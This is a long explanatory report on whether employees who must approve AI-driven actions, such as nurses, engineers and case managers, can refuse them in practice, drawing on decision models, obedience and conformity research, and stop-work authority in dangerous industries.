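# Pressure on employees who refuse to approve AI-driven actions, and whether refusal rights survive in practice

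## What is a right to refuse an AI-driven action?

A right to refuse an AI-driven action lets an employee say no, without punishment, to something an AI system recommends, has prepared or is about to do. Many organisations grant some version of this right by having a person check the system's output before it takes effect and expecting them to step in if it looks wrong. The value of the right depends on what happens when an employee refuses an action that a manager wants approved.

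In this report, the *approver* is the employee whose agreement the organisation needs before an AI-driven action goes ahead, or who may stop or reverse it. A *refusal right* is the approver's permission, under a law, a contract, a professional rule or company policy, to withhold that agreement without punishment. An *override* is a form of refusal in which the approver makes a decision that departs from the system's output, such as choosing a different treatment from the one an alert calls for. An approver can also refuse by leaving a change unsigned without proposing an alternative. *Informal pressure* means signals outside the written rules that make it harder to refuse, such as a deadline, a warning about money, or a remark about who has already agreed.

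Approvers work in very different jobs. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives the account of Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. An AI system flagged an elderly patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. He refused because he had seen that the woman had a dialysis catheter and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs.

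At NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, an algorithm predicted how many days of rehabilitation each patient would need, and case managers could press for more days, as Ross and Herman reported in 2023 for the health news site STAT.

In software, an engineer reviews a change written by an AI agent and decides whether it may reach the live system. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon now requires senior engineers to approve all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The details are uncertain, because *Scaling Software Engineering with AI*, from the engineer's newsletter Strategize Your Career, reports that Amazon issued a statement to correct the coverage.

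The last approver is a safety lead at an AI company who reads the test results for a new model and must agree before the company releases it. The release is the action, even if no AI system recommended it, and whatever the model later does for customers follows from it.

These people differ in what happens if they do nothing. A release or a code change cannot go ahead until the approver says yes, so the organisation needs the approver to act. In Hart's case, the alert had already started a protocol, and the fluids would have followed unless he objected. The case manager is a borderline approver, because the case manager could only make a recommendation and a physician reviewer at NaviHealth made the final decision.

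### Refusing, speaking up and whistleblowing

Refusal is easily confused with two other things worried employees do, speaking up and whistleblowing. An employee who speaks up asks a question or states a doubt, and the action may continue in the meantime. An employee who refuses withholds agreement or steps in to stop the action. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation.

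Refusing an AI-driven action is different from speaking up about a tool or blowing the whistle. Hart refused a particular step. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, spoke up when she questioned hospital leaders about a wearable monitor called BioButton before it reached her unit, but nobody had asked her to approve a particular step. She felt that the leaders took the nurses' questions as resistance to technology. The former NaviHealth employees who described the company's practices to Ross and Herman were blowing the whistle.

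Unlike whistleblowing, a refusal does not require wrongdoing. Hart accused nobody, and according to Scientific American, everyone involved acted in good faith. A refusal can also take effect immediately, whereas a whistleblower's report has no effect until its recipient acts. But an approver cannot stay anonymous, as a whistleblower sometimes can, because the approver's name is on the form and the manager who wanted approval knows who refused. Findings about whistleblowers therefore apply only partly to approvers.

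The *Right to Override Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, is about health professionals who override AI outputs. The bill's summary on congress.wiki lists protection for overriding or challenging a recommendation separately from protection for reporting safety concerns.

### Where the permission comes from

A statute can make it unlawful to punish a refusal and can give the employee somewhere to complain. The California Legislature's bill *AB2575* would declare it state policy that workers in direct patient care be free to use their professional judgment. Under the California proposal that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) reviewed in April, an employer could not retaliate against a worker who overrides a system's output, or asks to, because the worker judges that the patient's needs or the law require it. The proposal would also protect a worker who follows the output of a tool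 that the employer supplied. A worker who suffered retaliation could go to the state's Labor Commissioner, but that remedy comes afterward and would not stop a treatment such as fluids from being given at the bedside.

A professional licence gives the approver a duty at least as much as a permission. Nurses answer to a licensing authority for what they do to patients, whatever the AI system recommended, so "I could lose my licence" is a strong argument to give a manager. But the authority's role is to discipline nurses, and it does not normally restore shifts they lose for refusing. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly would add breaches of its AI rules to the grounds for disciplining registered nurses. It would also require employers to train nurses on a system's known failure modes and to let them see the inputs and key factors behind a recommendation. Nurses under such a law would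 have better grounds for refusing, and would face a greater risk of discipline if they went along.

A contract binds the employer to its written terms, which may be modest. Beebe's union contract entitled her to a formal discussion before the BioButtons arrived, which is much weaker than a right to refuse. National Nurses United's *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* (2024) goes much further and claims a right to override AI decisions, where clinically appropriate, without threat of discipline or dismissal. However, it is a union demand that no employer has signed.

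A right to refuse that comes from company policy is the easiest kind to create and to withdraw. Most engineering sign-off rests on company policy, as does stop-work authority, the rule at many industrial sites that any worker may halt a task they think is unsafe. The weakness is that a refusal will annoy the people who promised to allow it, or their subordinates. A policy can also grant less than staff assume. Beebe was once sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm had ignored her patient's leukaemia, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Hospital rules still allowed her only to ask a physician to approve an override.

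### Why human oversight needs someone who can say no

Refusal rights matter beyond the individual workplace because much AI policy relies on human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce an AI system's risks by monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Monitoring does not prevent harm unless someone can act on what they see. A radiologist who spots every error in an AI-written report but cannot correct any of them does not make the report more accurate. Anyone who offers oversight as a safeguard is therefore assuming that someone will refuse when necessary.

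Gaube and colleagues argue that to intervene, an overseer needs authority, skill, a correct understanding of the situation, coordination with other overseers, and willingness, which they tie to risk tolerance and a sense of responsibility. The intervention must also be feasible, given the effort it takes and the consequences of delay. A written right to refuse supplies the authority and may help a little with willingness, but it doesn't supply the other conditions.

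Neither of their lists has a separate entry for the personal consequences an overseer may face for intervening. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) does include one. Overseers must know that they may override, and overriding must not damage their careers where the organisation measures them on how many cases they process. The paper also warns that case-by-case approval becomes rubber-stamping as volume rises. In one illustration, a reviewer at a lender checks some three hundred proposals a day from an AI agent, which leaves about a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour day.

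Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "fictional human oversight" to describe a reviewer who is formally in place but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. They say the reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. Gaube and colleagues worry that this arrangement leaves the reviewer responsible for preventing harm without real power to do so. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, wants government agencies to make override rights "operationally meaningful, not only formally available". These are all arguments and frameworks, and Kasneci and Kasneci state explicitly that they do not estimate how common fictional oversight is.

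### Four tests of survival

"Operationally meaningful" is hard to check as it stands. It becomes easier to check if one follows a single refusal from start to finish. A refusal right survives in practice when:

1. the approver forms an objection;
2. the approver voices it;
3. the objection stops the action;
4. the approver is not worse off afterwards.

In this invented example, an engineer gets a message from her manager at 5 p.m. An AI agent has written a change to the live customer database that will merge duplicate records and delete the leftovers. Company policy requires a named engineer to approve any such change before it runs, and any engineer may decline without penalty. The manager adds that every hour of delay costs the company money and that two of the engineer's colleagues have already agreed.

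An employee reviewing an AI agent's code change may never form an objection. If the change is several hundred lines long and the agent's summary is tidy, she may read only the summary, assume her two colleagues read the code, and approve. They may have assumed the same about each other. Nobody has silenced her, and she has broken no rule. Habit can have a similar effect even when nobody is rushed. Spatola reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at catching even obvious errors when the system later went wrong.

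Or she reads the code and sees that the deletion is permanent and that nobody has tested the backup. To object, she would have to contradict two colleagues and hold up the work just after her manager told her the consequences of waiting. She types a question, deletes it and approves the action. The company's log shows the same approval it would if she had noticed nothing.

Suppose instead that she declines and says why. Her manager might have someone test the backup that evening and then ask her again. In that case the right has worked, even though her refusal was not final, because the action waited until somebody dealt with her objection. The right fails if the manager leaves the backup untested and gets a third colleague to approve the action. Soon the manager may be able to use an AI instead of a third colleague. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026)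 reports that GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code, now lets its AI assistant Copilot approve proposed changes as well as comment on them.

NaviHealth staff described an objection that failed in this way. Care coordinators recorded that patients still needed treatment, but a physician reviewer repeatedly overturned their recommendations. In messages obtained by Ross and Herman, a supervisor told the coordinators that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager said the company knew of no such complaint and trains its reviewers to read every document in a case.

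Last, the right can fail after a refusal has been accepted. The engineer declines and the change stops, but at her next performance review her manager writes that she slows delivery, and an interesting project goes to one of the colleagues who agreed. This is retaliation if her refusal is the reason, since retaliation includes poor ratings and lost assignments as well as dismissal. But nobody mentions the database, so she would have a hard time proving the link. Former NaviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that when staff repeatedly tried to extend care past the predicted date, managers asked whether they needed retraining, which is equally easy to deny as retaliation. Colleagues who see this have a reason to keep their own objections to themselves.

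The refusal counts even if the engineer was wrong and the backup was fine. A right that covers only correct refusals is of little use at 5 p.m., because nobody knows yet whether the refusal is correct.

### Why the evidence is scarce

The wording of the company's policy is the same in every version of the story, and its records are little more help in telling the versions apart. If the engineer misses the problem, or sees it and keeps quiet, the only trace is an approval. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a high rate of unchanged approvals may mean that the model is good or that the review is a formality. Counting punished refusals has a similar flaw, because a company with none may have tolerant managers or staff who never refuse.

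Even a successful refusal can go unrecorded for years. The AI Incident Database's *Nurses* page lists Hart's case under February 2026, with a single report, although he said it happened a few years earlier. The NaviHealth accounts exist because former employees agreed to talk, and Ross and Herman granted anonymity to five who feared professional and legal retaliation. Research that relies on such accounts will miss approvers who gave in and never told anyone.

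Organisations could uncover some of this by planting known errors and counting how many their reviewers catch, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend. But if a planted error got through, they would not know whether the reviewer had missed it or had seen it and decided to say nothing.

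## How do deadlines, cost warnings and claims that others have approved make refusal costly?

The engineer who must decide on a database change at 5 p.m. does not know whether it is harmful. If she approves it and it destroys customer records, she will face some kind of consequence. She will also face consequences if she refuses, because her manager wanted her to approve it, and this may happen even if she was right to refuse. A short calculation shows how much her interests can differ from the company's, and how each part of her manager's message affects them.

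### The approver's own calculation

Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the approver's personal loss if she approves a harmful action, and *C* her personal loss if she refuses. She loses *p* × *L* on average by approving and *C* by refusing. If she considered only her own interest, she would therefore refuse when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/*L*. That ratio is her threshold for refusing.

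The company also has a threshold, which is the cost of the delay divided by the cost of the harm. If a delay costs $20,000 and losing the records would cost $2 million, the company should want a refusal whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. If refusing costs the engineer the equivalent of half a month's pay, through a smaller bonus and a worse relationship with her manager, and approving a harmful change would cost her two months' pay, her threshold is 25%. These figures are invented, but a similar gap arises whenever the approver bears much of the cost of refusing and little of the harm.

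When the chance of harm is between 1% and 25%, the employee approves actions that the company should want her to refuse. At 10%, for example, the company's expected loss is $200,000 if it goes ahead and $20,000 if it waits. Her own expected loss is a fifth of a month's pay if she approves and half a month's pay if she refuses, so approving is the better choice for her.

The company could lower her threshold to 1% by punishing bad approvals more heavily, but the punishment would have to equal fifty months' pay. Or it could cut the cost of refusing to a fiftieth of a month's pay, about $200 for someone who earns $10,000 a month. The second option is much more practical. But refusals can also be too common. If refusing cost nothing, a purely self-interested approver would block anything with the slightest risk, and a nurse who fears for her licence may already refuse more than the hospital would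 like.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who chooses between a safe and a risky option after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The person knows some things that the algorithm doesn't, such as how a defendant answered questions in court. But a person who goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong faces an extra personal penalty, such as an audit or a public backlash. In the model, people therefore follow the algorithm too often and waste some of their own knowledge. As a partial remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm make no recommendation when it is least sure. The paper is theoretical and contains no data on real decisions.

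In their model, the extra penalty falls only on mistaken departures. If the engineer bore the penalty *C* only when her refusal proved unnecessary, she would refuse when *p* × *L* exceeded (1 − *p*) × *C*. Her threshold would be *C*/(*C* + *L*), or 20%, which is slightly below 25% but still far above 1%. Penalizing only mistaken refusals also requires somebody to find out whether she was right. A colleague could do so by testing the backup that evening. But if the team drops or rewrites the change, nobody learns what the original would have done, and she bears the penalty for the delay whether or not she was right.

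In general, the delay a refusal causes is easier to see than the loss it prevents. The delay shows up in the schedule, but nobody notices that records which would have been lost are still there. If the engineer earned credit worth one month's pay for a good refusal, her threshold for refusing would fall from 25% to about 17%. She will rarely get that credit, though, because nobody saw the accident she prevented.

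The calculation leaves out a lot. Many approvers care about the patient or the customer as well as about blame, which raises *L*. It matters to them whether refusing will change anything. If there is an even chance that the manager will find someone else to approve, a refusal prevents half as much harm on average, so the risk must be twice as high to justify refusing for an approver who cares only about preventing harm. People at work also don't compute ratios. The model is useful mainly for separating the effects a manager's message can have. The message can change how dangerous the action looks, how much blame the approver expects for a bad approval, or how much she expects to suffer for a refusal.

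### Deadlines

A deadline first limits how much an engineer can check. If she has ten minutes, she may read only the AI agent's summary, and the change will look safe to her.

The best-known experiment on hurry tested whether people would help a stranger, not whether they would approve an action. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 seminary students one at a time to give a talk in another building and placed a man slumped in a doorway on their route. Of the students who believed they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were already late. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the explanation Darley and Batson considered is more useful. Some students in a hurry may not have taken in what they saw, while others did but were torn between the man and the person waiting for them. A deadline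 at work can likewise keep an employee from noticing a problem, or leave them torn about acting on it because someone is nearly always waiting.

Anaesthetists are a closer match for the approver. Surgery cannot start until the anaesthetist agrees to put the patient to sleep, and a surgeon who wants to begin is often nearby. *Production Pressures*, published on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, distinguishes time pressure (having to do a task quickly) from production pressure (having to produce at the expense of safety). It cites a survey by Gaba and colleagues that asked Californian anaesthetists about both. In that survey, 49% of respondents had seen a colleague pressed into giving anaesthesia in a way they thought unsafe. Their examples included non-urgent operations on patients whom nobody had evaluated properly.

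Gaba and colleagues wrote to 647 anaesthetists and 47% replied, so people with bad experiences may have been more willing to reply. Replies to the first and second mailings were similar, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. The 49% is the share of anaesthetists who had ever witnessed such a case, perhaps only once in twenty years, not a rate per operation. Several of them may have had the same colleague in mind.

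A later survey of trainees also had a low response rate. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), which sponsored the research, reported that the trainees who answered described similar pressure, but it conceded that the effect on patients was unclear. In *Patient Safety and Production Pressure*, Blitt (2001), an anaesthetist in private practice, described the ordinary form of this pressure, in which the surgical list is running late, the surgeon is impatient, and the anaesthetist becomes reluctant to cancel or reschedule. APSF's *Production Pressure and Anesthesia Professionals* calls the problem a "thorny and, so far, unyielding threat" after more than two decades of work on it.

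One experiment suggests that a busier approver does not always refuse less. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) put 59 Canadian students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine into a simulated emergency. An actor playing a senior doctor repeatedly failed to place a breathing tube in a mannequin while its oxygen level fell. For 29 of the students, a second actor played the patient's distraught sister and questioned everyone in the room. Violato and colleagues expected this distraction to make students more compliant, but 25 of those 29 challenged the doctor directly, compared with 13 of the other 30. Nearly all of the difference came from the respiratory therapy students.

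The sister was a distraction, but she was also a second person on the patient's side, and the researchers noted that her distress seemed to spur some students to act. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about deadlines, though it suggests that pressure can favour refusal when it comes from the person who would be harmed. At 5 p.m. the manager is in the room, but the customers whose records are at risk are not there to press for refusal.

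### Warnings about cost

The manager told the engineer that every hour of delay costs the company money. This may be true, and she needs to know it. If the delay would cost $100,000 instead of $20,000, the company's own threshold rises from 1% to 5%, so she should tolerate more risk. A manager who mentions money isn't necessarily trying to intimidate anyone.

But the same sentence raises *C*. Until then, the change was late because nobody had tested the backup. Once the manager has told her what waiting costs and asked her for a decision, the delay looks like her fault rather than that of the person who skipped the test. She also knows that her manager is counting the hours, and she can guess that the count may come up at her next review. Researchers have run separate experiments on how managers treat people who overrule an AI.

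Cost warnings also tend to give a figure only for the cost of waiting. The manager knows what an hour's wait costs but has no figure for losing the records, so the engineer weighs a definite sum against a vague worry. A cost warning that gave both figures, such as "Waiting costs $20,000 and losing the records would cost $2 million", would make her more likely to refuse.

Prospect theory gives a reason to expect the warning to affect the engineer more than the sum alone would justify. It holds that people feel a loss, measured from some reference point, more keenly than a gain of the same size. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which draws on this theory, the algorithm's recommendation sets the reference point. A schedule could plausibly do the same. If the engineer assumes the change will run tonight, a delay feels like a loss she has caused, whereas if she assumes someone will test backups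 first, the same delay is part of the job.

The anaesthesia survey offers some support from real work. The anaesthetists reported pressure from surgeons to go ahead with cases instead of cancelling them, and pressure from within themselves to get along with surgeons and avoid delays. They also wanted to avoid lawsuits, which is a reason for caution, so in the model's terms they felt both *C* and *L*. Those paid per case perceived some of the pressure differently from those on a salary. The survey does not separate the effect of a cost warning from the effect of the surgeon who delivers it.

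### Instructions from someone senior

A manager's request carries authority even when it is not an order. The classic evidence on authority comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962. A participant acting as "teacher" gave fake electric shocks, which he believed were real, to a "learner" in another room. An experimenter told him to continue as the voltage rose and the learner cried out. In the standard version, 25 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

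That version was one of many. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum overall. The rate swung widely with the details:

| What Milgram changed | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 25 of 40 |
| Two other teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
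| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 |
| The experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| The participant chooses the voltage himself | 1 of 40 |

Several of these rows are relevant to approvers. When someone else gave the shocks and the participant only read out the questions, almost everyone carried on. An engineer who clicks "approve" while an AI agent deletes the records is also one step away from the act, and the customers are further away than Milgram's learner was. But unlike the participant who read out questions, she holds a veto, and her job explicitly allows her to refuse. The experimenter never told his participants that they could. The last row probably exaggerates the effect of an order, since a participant who could choose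 any voltage had no reason to pick a high one.

Haslam and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the data. Each version had only 20 or 40 participants. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to keep people going, and many participants doubted that the shocks were real, which makes it hard to know what their obedience meant. Some people also obey for reasons other than fear. In a more recent obedience experiment, *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), participants who had followed orders to shock another person explained why, and wanting to help the science came up 31 times out of 70. An employee who believes in a project may approve a doubtful step for a similar reason.

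Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a teaching site's review of the research, describes a study of hospital nurses by Charles Hofling and colleagues. A stranger telephoned nurses on night duty, introduced himself as "Dr Smith" and ordered 20 milligrams of an invented drug whose label gave 10 as the daily maximum. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Hospital rules forbade orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give it anyway, and an observer stopped them.

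Interviews afterwards showed that about half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, so they never formed an objection. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also explained that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse declined, and that a nurse who regularly refused would have had a difficult life on the ward. None of this pressure came from the written rules, which supported refusing.

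Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson found nearly the opposite. They telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose, and only 2 got ready to give it. Unlike in Hofling's study, the caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was the familiar sedative Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Because all three conditions changed together, their effects can't be separated. Both studies were also very small. They suggest that nurses mostly comply unless they understand the drug and have someone to ask. An approver who faces an AI system's unexplained output, alone and late in the day, is more like Hofling's nurses than Rank and Jacobson's.

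The more recent evidence falls in between. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, also reviewed on the site, a senior doctor gave 48 pediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 followed it. Teams were more likely to comply when the doctor's manner was more hierarchical, but this is only an association because the experimenters did not deliberately vary his manner.

A senior person can also lower *L* by offering to take the blame, as Hofling's caller did when he promised to sign the form. In the breathing-tube simulation, the doctor had a prepared reply for anyone who objected: "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here". All 21 students who never challenged him had heard it, and a few of them backed away from the bed afterwards. Another 28 students heard it and challenged him anyway, some by answering that the patient was their responsibility too.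 The reply's effect is hard to measure because Violato and colleagues did not assign it at random, and ten students objected so quickly that it came too late to affect them. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, describes a compatible result from a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass, in which nurses who had not complied with a doctor's inappropriate order felt more personally responsible.

Refusing a superior is not always an ordeal. In *Risky procedures by nurses in hospitals*, de Bie, Cuperus-Bosma and van der Jagt (2004) surveyed nurses and doctors about refusals to carry out certain procedures, and more than three quarters reported no problems. But what people say in surveys can differ from what they do. When Hofling's team described the telephone call to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said that they would refuse.

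### "Two of your colleagues have already agreed"

This remark affects the engineer in two ways that are easy to confuse. It makes her the odd one out if she refuses, which raises *C*. It also gives her a reason to think the change is safe, which lowers her estimate of *p*.

The psychologist Solomon Asch made the first effect famous by asking people which of three lines matched a fourth. People almost never got this wrong alone, but Asch had them answer after a group of his accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he reported that a single accomplice had very little effect, two produced errors on 13.6% of the trials, and three on 31.8%. Larger groups added little more. On this evidence, the manager's two colleagues would have a real but modest influence, and a third would increase it considerably.

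Most of those who gave way did so to avoid standing out and privately knew that the majority was wrong, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*. About a quarter never gave way. When one accomplice disagreed with the majority, conformity fell by about 80%, and the two rebellious teachers in Milgram's series had a similar effect. The engineer might therefore have refused easily if the manager had told her that a third colleague said no.

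Attempts to replicate Asch's conformity result have had mixed outcomes. A British replication in 1980 found almost no conformity, and some psychologists concluded that his result reflected 1950s America. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* notes other uneven results, including when researchers replaced the line-length task with something more ambiguous. But *The power of social influence* (2023), a replication with 210 participants, found an error rate of 33%, close to Asch's own. Paying people for correct answers reduced it to 25%. This offers some hope that high stakes will make approvers more independent, though 25% is still a high error rate for judging the length of a line.

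An engineer could feel more pressure to conform than Asch's participants did because, unlike them, she has to keep working with her colleagues. She could also feel less, because she has only her manager's word that her colleagues approved, while the participants heard each wrong answer spoken in the same room.

The second effect, an information cascade, can occur without social discomfort. It begins when earlier decisions outweigh anything the next person could find out on her own. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people who learn from each other's decisions can all end up ignoring what they know themselves.

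Suppose the database change is initially as likely to be safe as harmful, and each engineer who reads the code judges it correctly 70% of the time. Our engineer reads it and thinks it is harmful, but her manager says her two colleagues have approved it. If both colleagues read the code independently and thought it safe, her reading cancels one of theirs, and the probability that the change is safe is 70%. If the second colleague merely copied the first, there is one reading on each side, and the probability is 50%. If the manager's claim is false, she has only her own reading, and the probability is 30%. The manager's words are the same in all three cases, so she can't tell from them which probability is right.

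The third engineer asked to approve a change usually can't tell whether the earlier approvals reflect what her colleagues saw, and neither could the second. He knew that one person had approved. If he saw danger, his reading and that approval balanced, and he might as well have tossed a coin. Allowing for that possibility, a third engineer who sees danger should still put the chance that the change is safe at about 57%. If she goes with the more likely answer, she approves despite the danger she saw. The fourth engineer learns nothing from that approval and does the same, as does everyone after. Under these assumptions, about one in five harmful changes gets the first two approvals, and adding approvers after that won't stop them, even though most of those approvers will see the danger.

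Going with the more likely answer is a bad rule when the harm from an unsafe change is a hundred times the harm from waiting. Most approvers also have reason to start with much better than even odds that a change is safe. The next table adds a change that starts out 80% likely to be safe, and gives the probability of safety that the engineer should assign after seeing danger herself.

| What lies behind the claim | Starting from 50% safe | Starting from 80% safe |
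|---|---|---|
| Two independent approvals | 70% | 90% |
| The second colleague copied the first | 50% | 80% |
| The claim is false | 30% | 63% |

With her personal threshold of 25%, the engineer approves when she thinks the change is at least 75% likely to be safe. If she starts from 80% and relies only on her own reading, she refuses. If she believes that even one colleague really checked the code, she approves. The company needs 99%, so it should want her to refuse in every row. One sentence that she cannot check has changed her answer without anyone threatening her.

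People do form cascades in laboratory experiments, but less readily than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments and found that the average player went against her own information only when the odds that it was wrong were better than two to one. An engineer who behaved this way would give way to two independent approvals, where the odds are seven to three, but not to one approval and a copy of it. The players could trust that the earlier decisions had really been made, while an engineer who is told that others have approved may not be able to.

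Independence is harder to judge when the reviewers are AIs. If the same model wrote a change and then approved it, or approved it twice, a single blind spot could lead to every approval, and together they may provide little more assurance than one.

### Silence without a threat

Research on employee silence suggests that a manager applying these pressures often doesn't need to mention punishment. Morrison and Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that many organisations develop a shared belief that raising problems is pointless or dangerous. They traced this belief to managers who dislike negative feedback and assume they know best, and who therefore create few channels for hearing bad news. That paper was theoretical, but in a later study with Hewlin they interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern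 with a superior.

Across four studies in *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) identified five beliefs about speaking up that employees tend to take for granted: the boss will take criticism of a procedure personally, one needs solid data or a solution before speaking, one must not go over the boss's head, one must not embarrass the boss in public, and speaking up damages careers. People who held these beliefs more strongly reported staying silent more. An employee may bring the beliefs from an earlier job, or from childhood, and apply them to a manager who would have welcomed the objection.

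The belief that an objection needs solid data especially weakens a right to refuse. The engineer cannot prove that the backup will fail, because nobody has tested it. If she thinks she needs proof, her threshold for refusing rises from 25% to near certainty. Engineers were in the same position in the teleconference before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch.

These studies rely largely on people's own accounts of their silence, and they concern speaking up in general. The engineer's position is somewhat different because the change can't go ahead until she answers, so she has to type "approved" to keep her doubts to herself.

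The breathing-tube simulation did not count towards the students' grades, and about three weeks earlier they had practised in class how to speak up for a patient's safety. According to Violato and colleagues, every student realised that the patient was in danger. The 21 who never challenged the doctor still asked him questions, offered help and read the falling oxygen level aloud, on average more often than the students who did challenge him.

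## Do workers in dangerous industries use their authority to stop work?

Employers in many high-risk industries try to prevent this kind of silence by giving every worker stop-work authority. Researchers have asked workers whether they use it, and one rode along with repair crews to observe. Their findings differ on how hard it is to stop work.

### How a stop-work policy should run

The United Steelworkers union's guide *Stop Work Authority* (2022) describes a strong form of this authority. Under it, any worker who reasonably believes that a task is unsafe may halt it without being punished, even if that shuts down a major operation. The job stays stopped until someone has investigated the hazard and dealt with it to the satisfaction of the workers, the union and management.

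US law requires a weaker version of stop-work authority on offshore oil and gas facilities. The federal rule, published on eCFR, gives all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work or decline a task when danger is imminent. Imminent danger covers anything that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone, or to significantly harm the environment. Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately. Work resumes when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that there is no imminent danger, and the company must record that decision in writing.

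The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, objected that management chooses the person with ultimate work authority (CSB, 2016). The company therefore decides when its own stopped work restarts, and the rule gives a worker who disagrees no way to call in the regulator. In Norway, by contrast, a safety representative may halt immediately dangerous work until the labour inspectorate decides whether it can continue. In Britain, if two safety representatives report an imminent risk, the manager of the installation must tell a government inspector, who can prohibit the activity.

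CSB also considered "imminent" danger too strict a test. Rigs rely on several safeguards, so losing one may not cause an accident straight away, but CSB argued that losing a critical one should be enough to stop work. The backup in the database example is such a safeguard, since the deletion may well go smoothly without it.

Stopping work also achieves little if the employer can give the job to someone more willing. In Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, the corporate safety manager Eric Bertolet says that an employer can't simply replace the worker who objected and must look for the cause of the hazard. Approvers of AI-driven actions usually halt someone else's job, and the article says workers who do that have less legal protection than those who refuse their own dangerous task.

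### What workers say holds them back

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping work depends partly on an individual's willingness and partly on the procedural, social, technical and non-technical conditions around the decision.

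The social conditions included fear of how others would respond, disagreement about the size of the risk, and doubt about whether colleagues would find the objector credible. Job security and experience also mattered. A written procedure or stop-work policy helped because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping. General support from managers and the team also helped. But the researchers relied on what workers told them in a meeting. David Provan, one of the four, later acknowledged on his podcast that they had never watched anyone decide to stop.

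A much larger survey found that permission alone doesn't get people to step in. Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011), in *Study*, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, two-thirds of them in oil and gas services. Respondents said they saw about three unsafe acts a week and intervened in 39% of them. Yet 97% said they had the authority to stop work, according to Drilling Contractor (2014), a trade magazine.

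When asked why they had not intervened, 25% said that the other person would become angry or defensive, and 19% said that it would make no difference. People did react defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%. But the belief that intervening makes no difference seems too pessimistic, because respondents said that 79% of interventions changed the behaviour at once. However, people may have intervened mainly when they expected to succeed.

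Accounts of this survey differ on whether workers feared their bosses. EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* reports that respondents did not say supervisors discouraged them from stopping work. In Safety+Health's article, a director at the RAD Group, the consultancy that ran the survey, says workers feared retribution. That article also reports that more than 60% of workers would not speak up, but the survey found that workers let about 60% of unsafe acts pass. This finding doesn't show how many workers stay silent, because the same worker may step in on some occasions and not others. The RAD Group also sells training, so it had a commercial interest in finding that workers don't know how to intervene.

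### A water utility where crews stopped all the time

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes workers who often stopped work and saw it as unremarkable. Rae also worked on the focus groups. Havinga spent three months at a water utility, originally to study how the company's safety rules affected frontline work. He became interested in stopping work when he overheard two fairly new operators discussing which jobs they ought to hand over.

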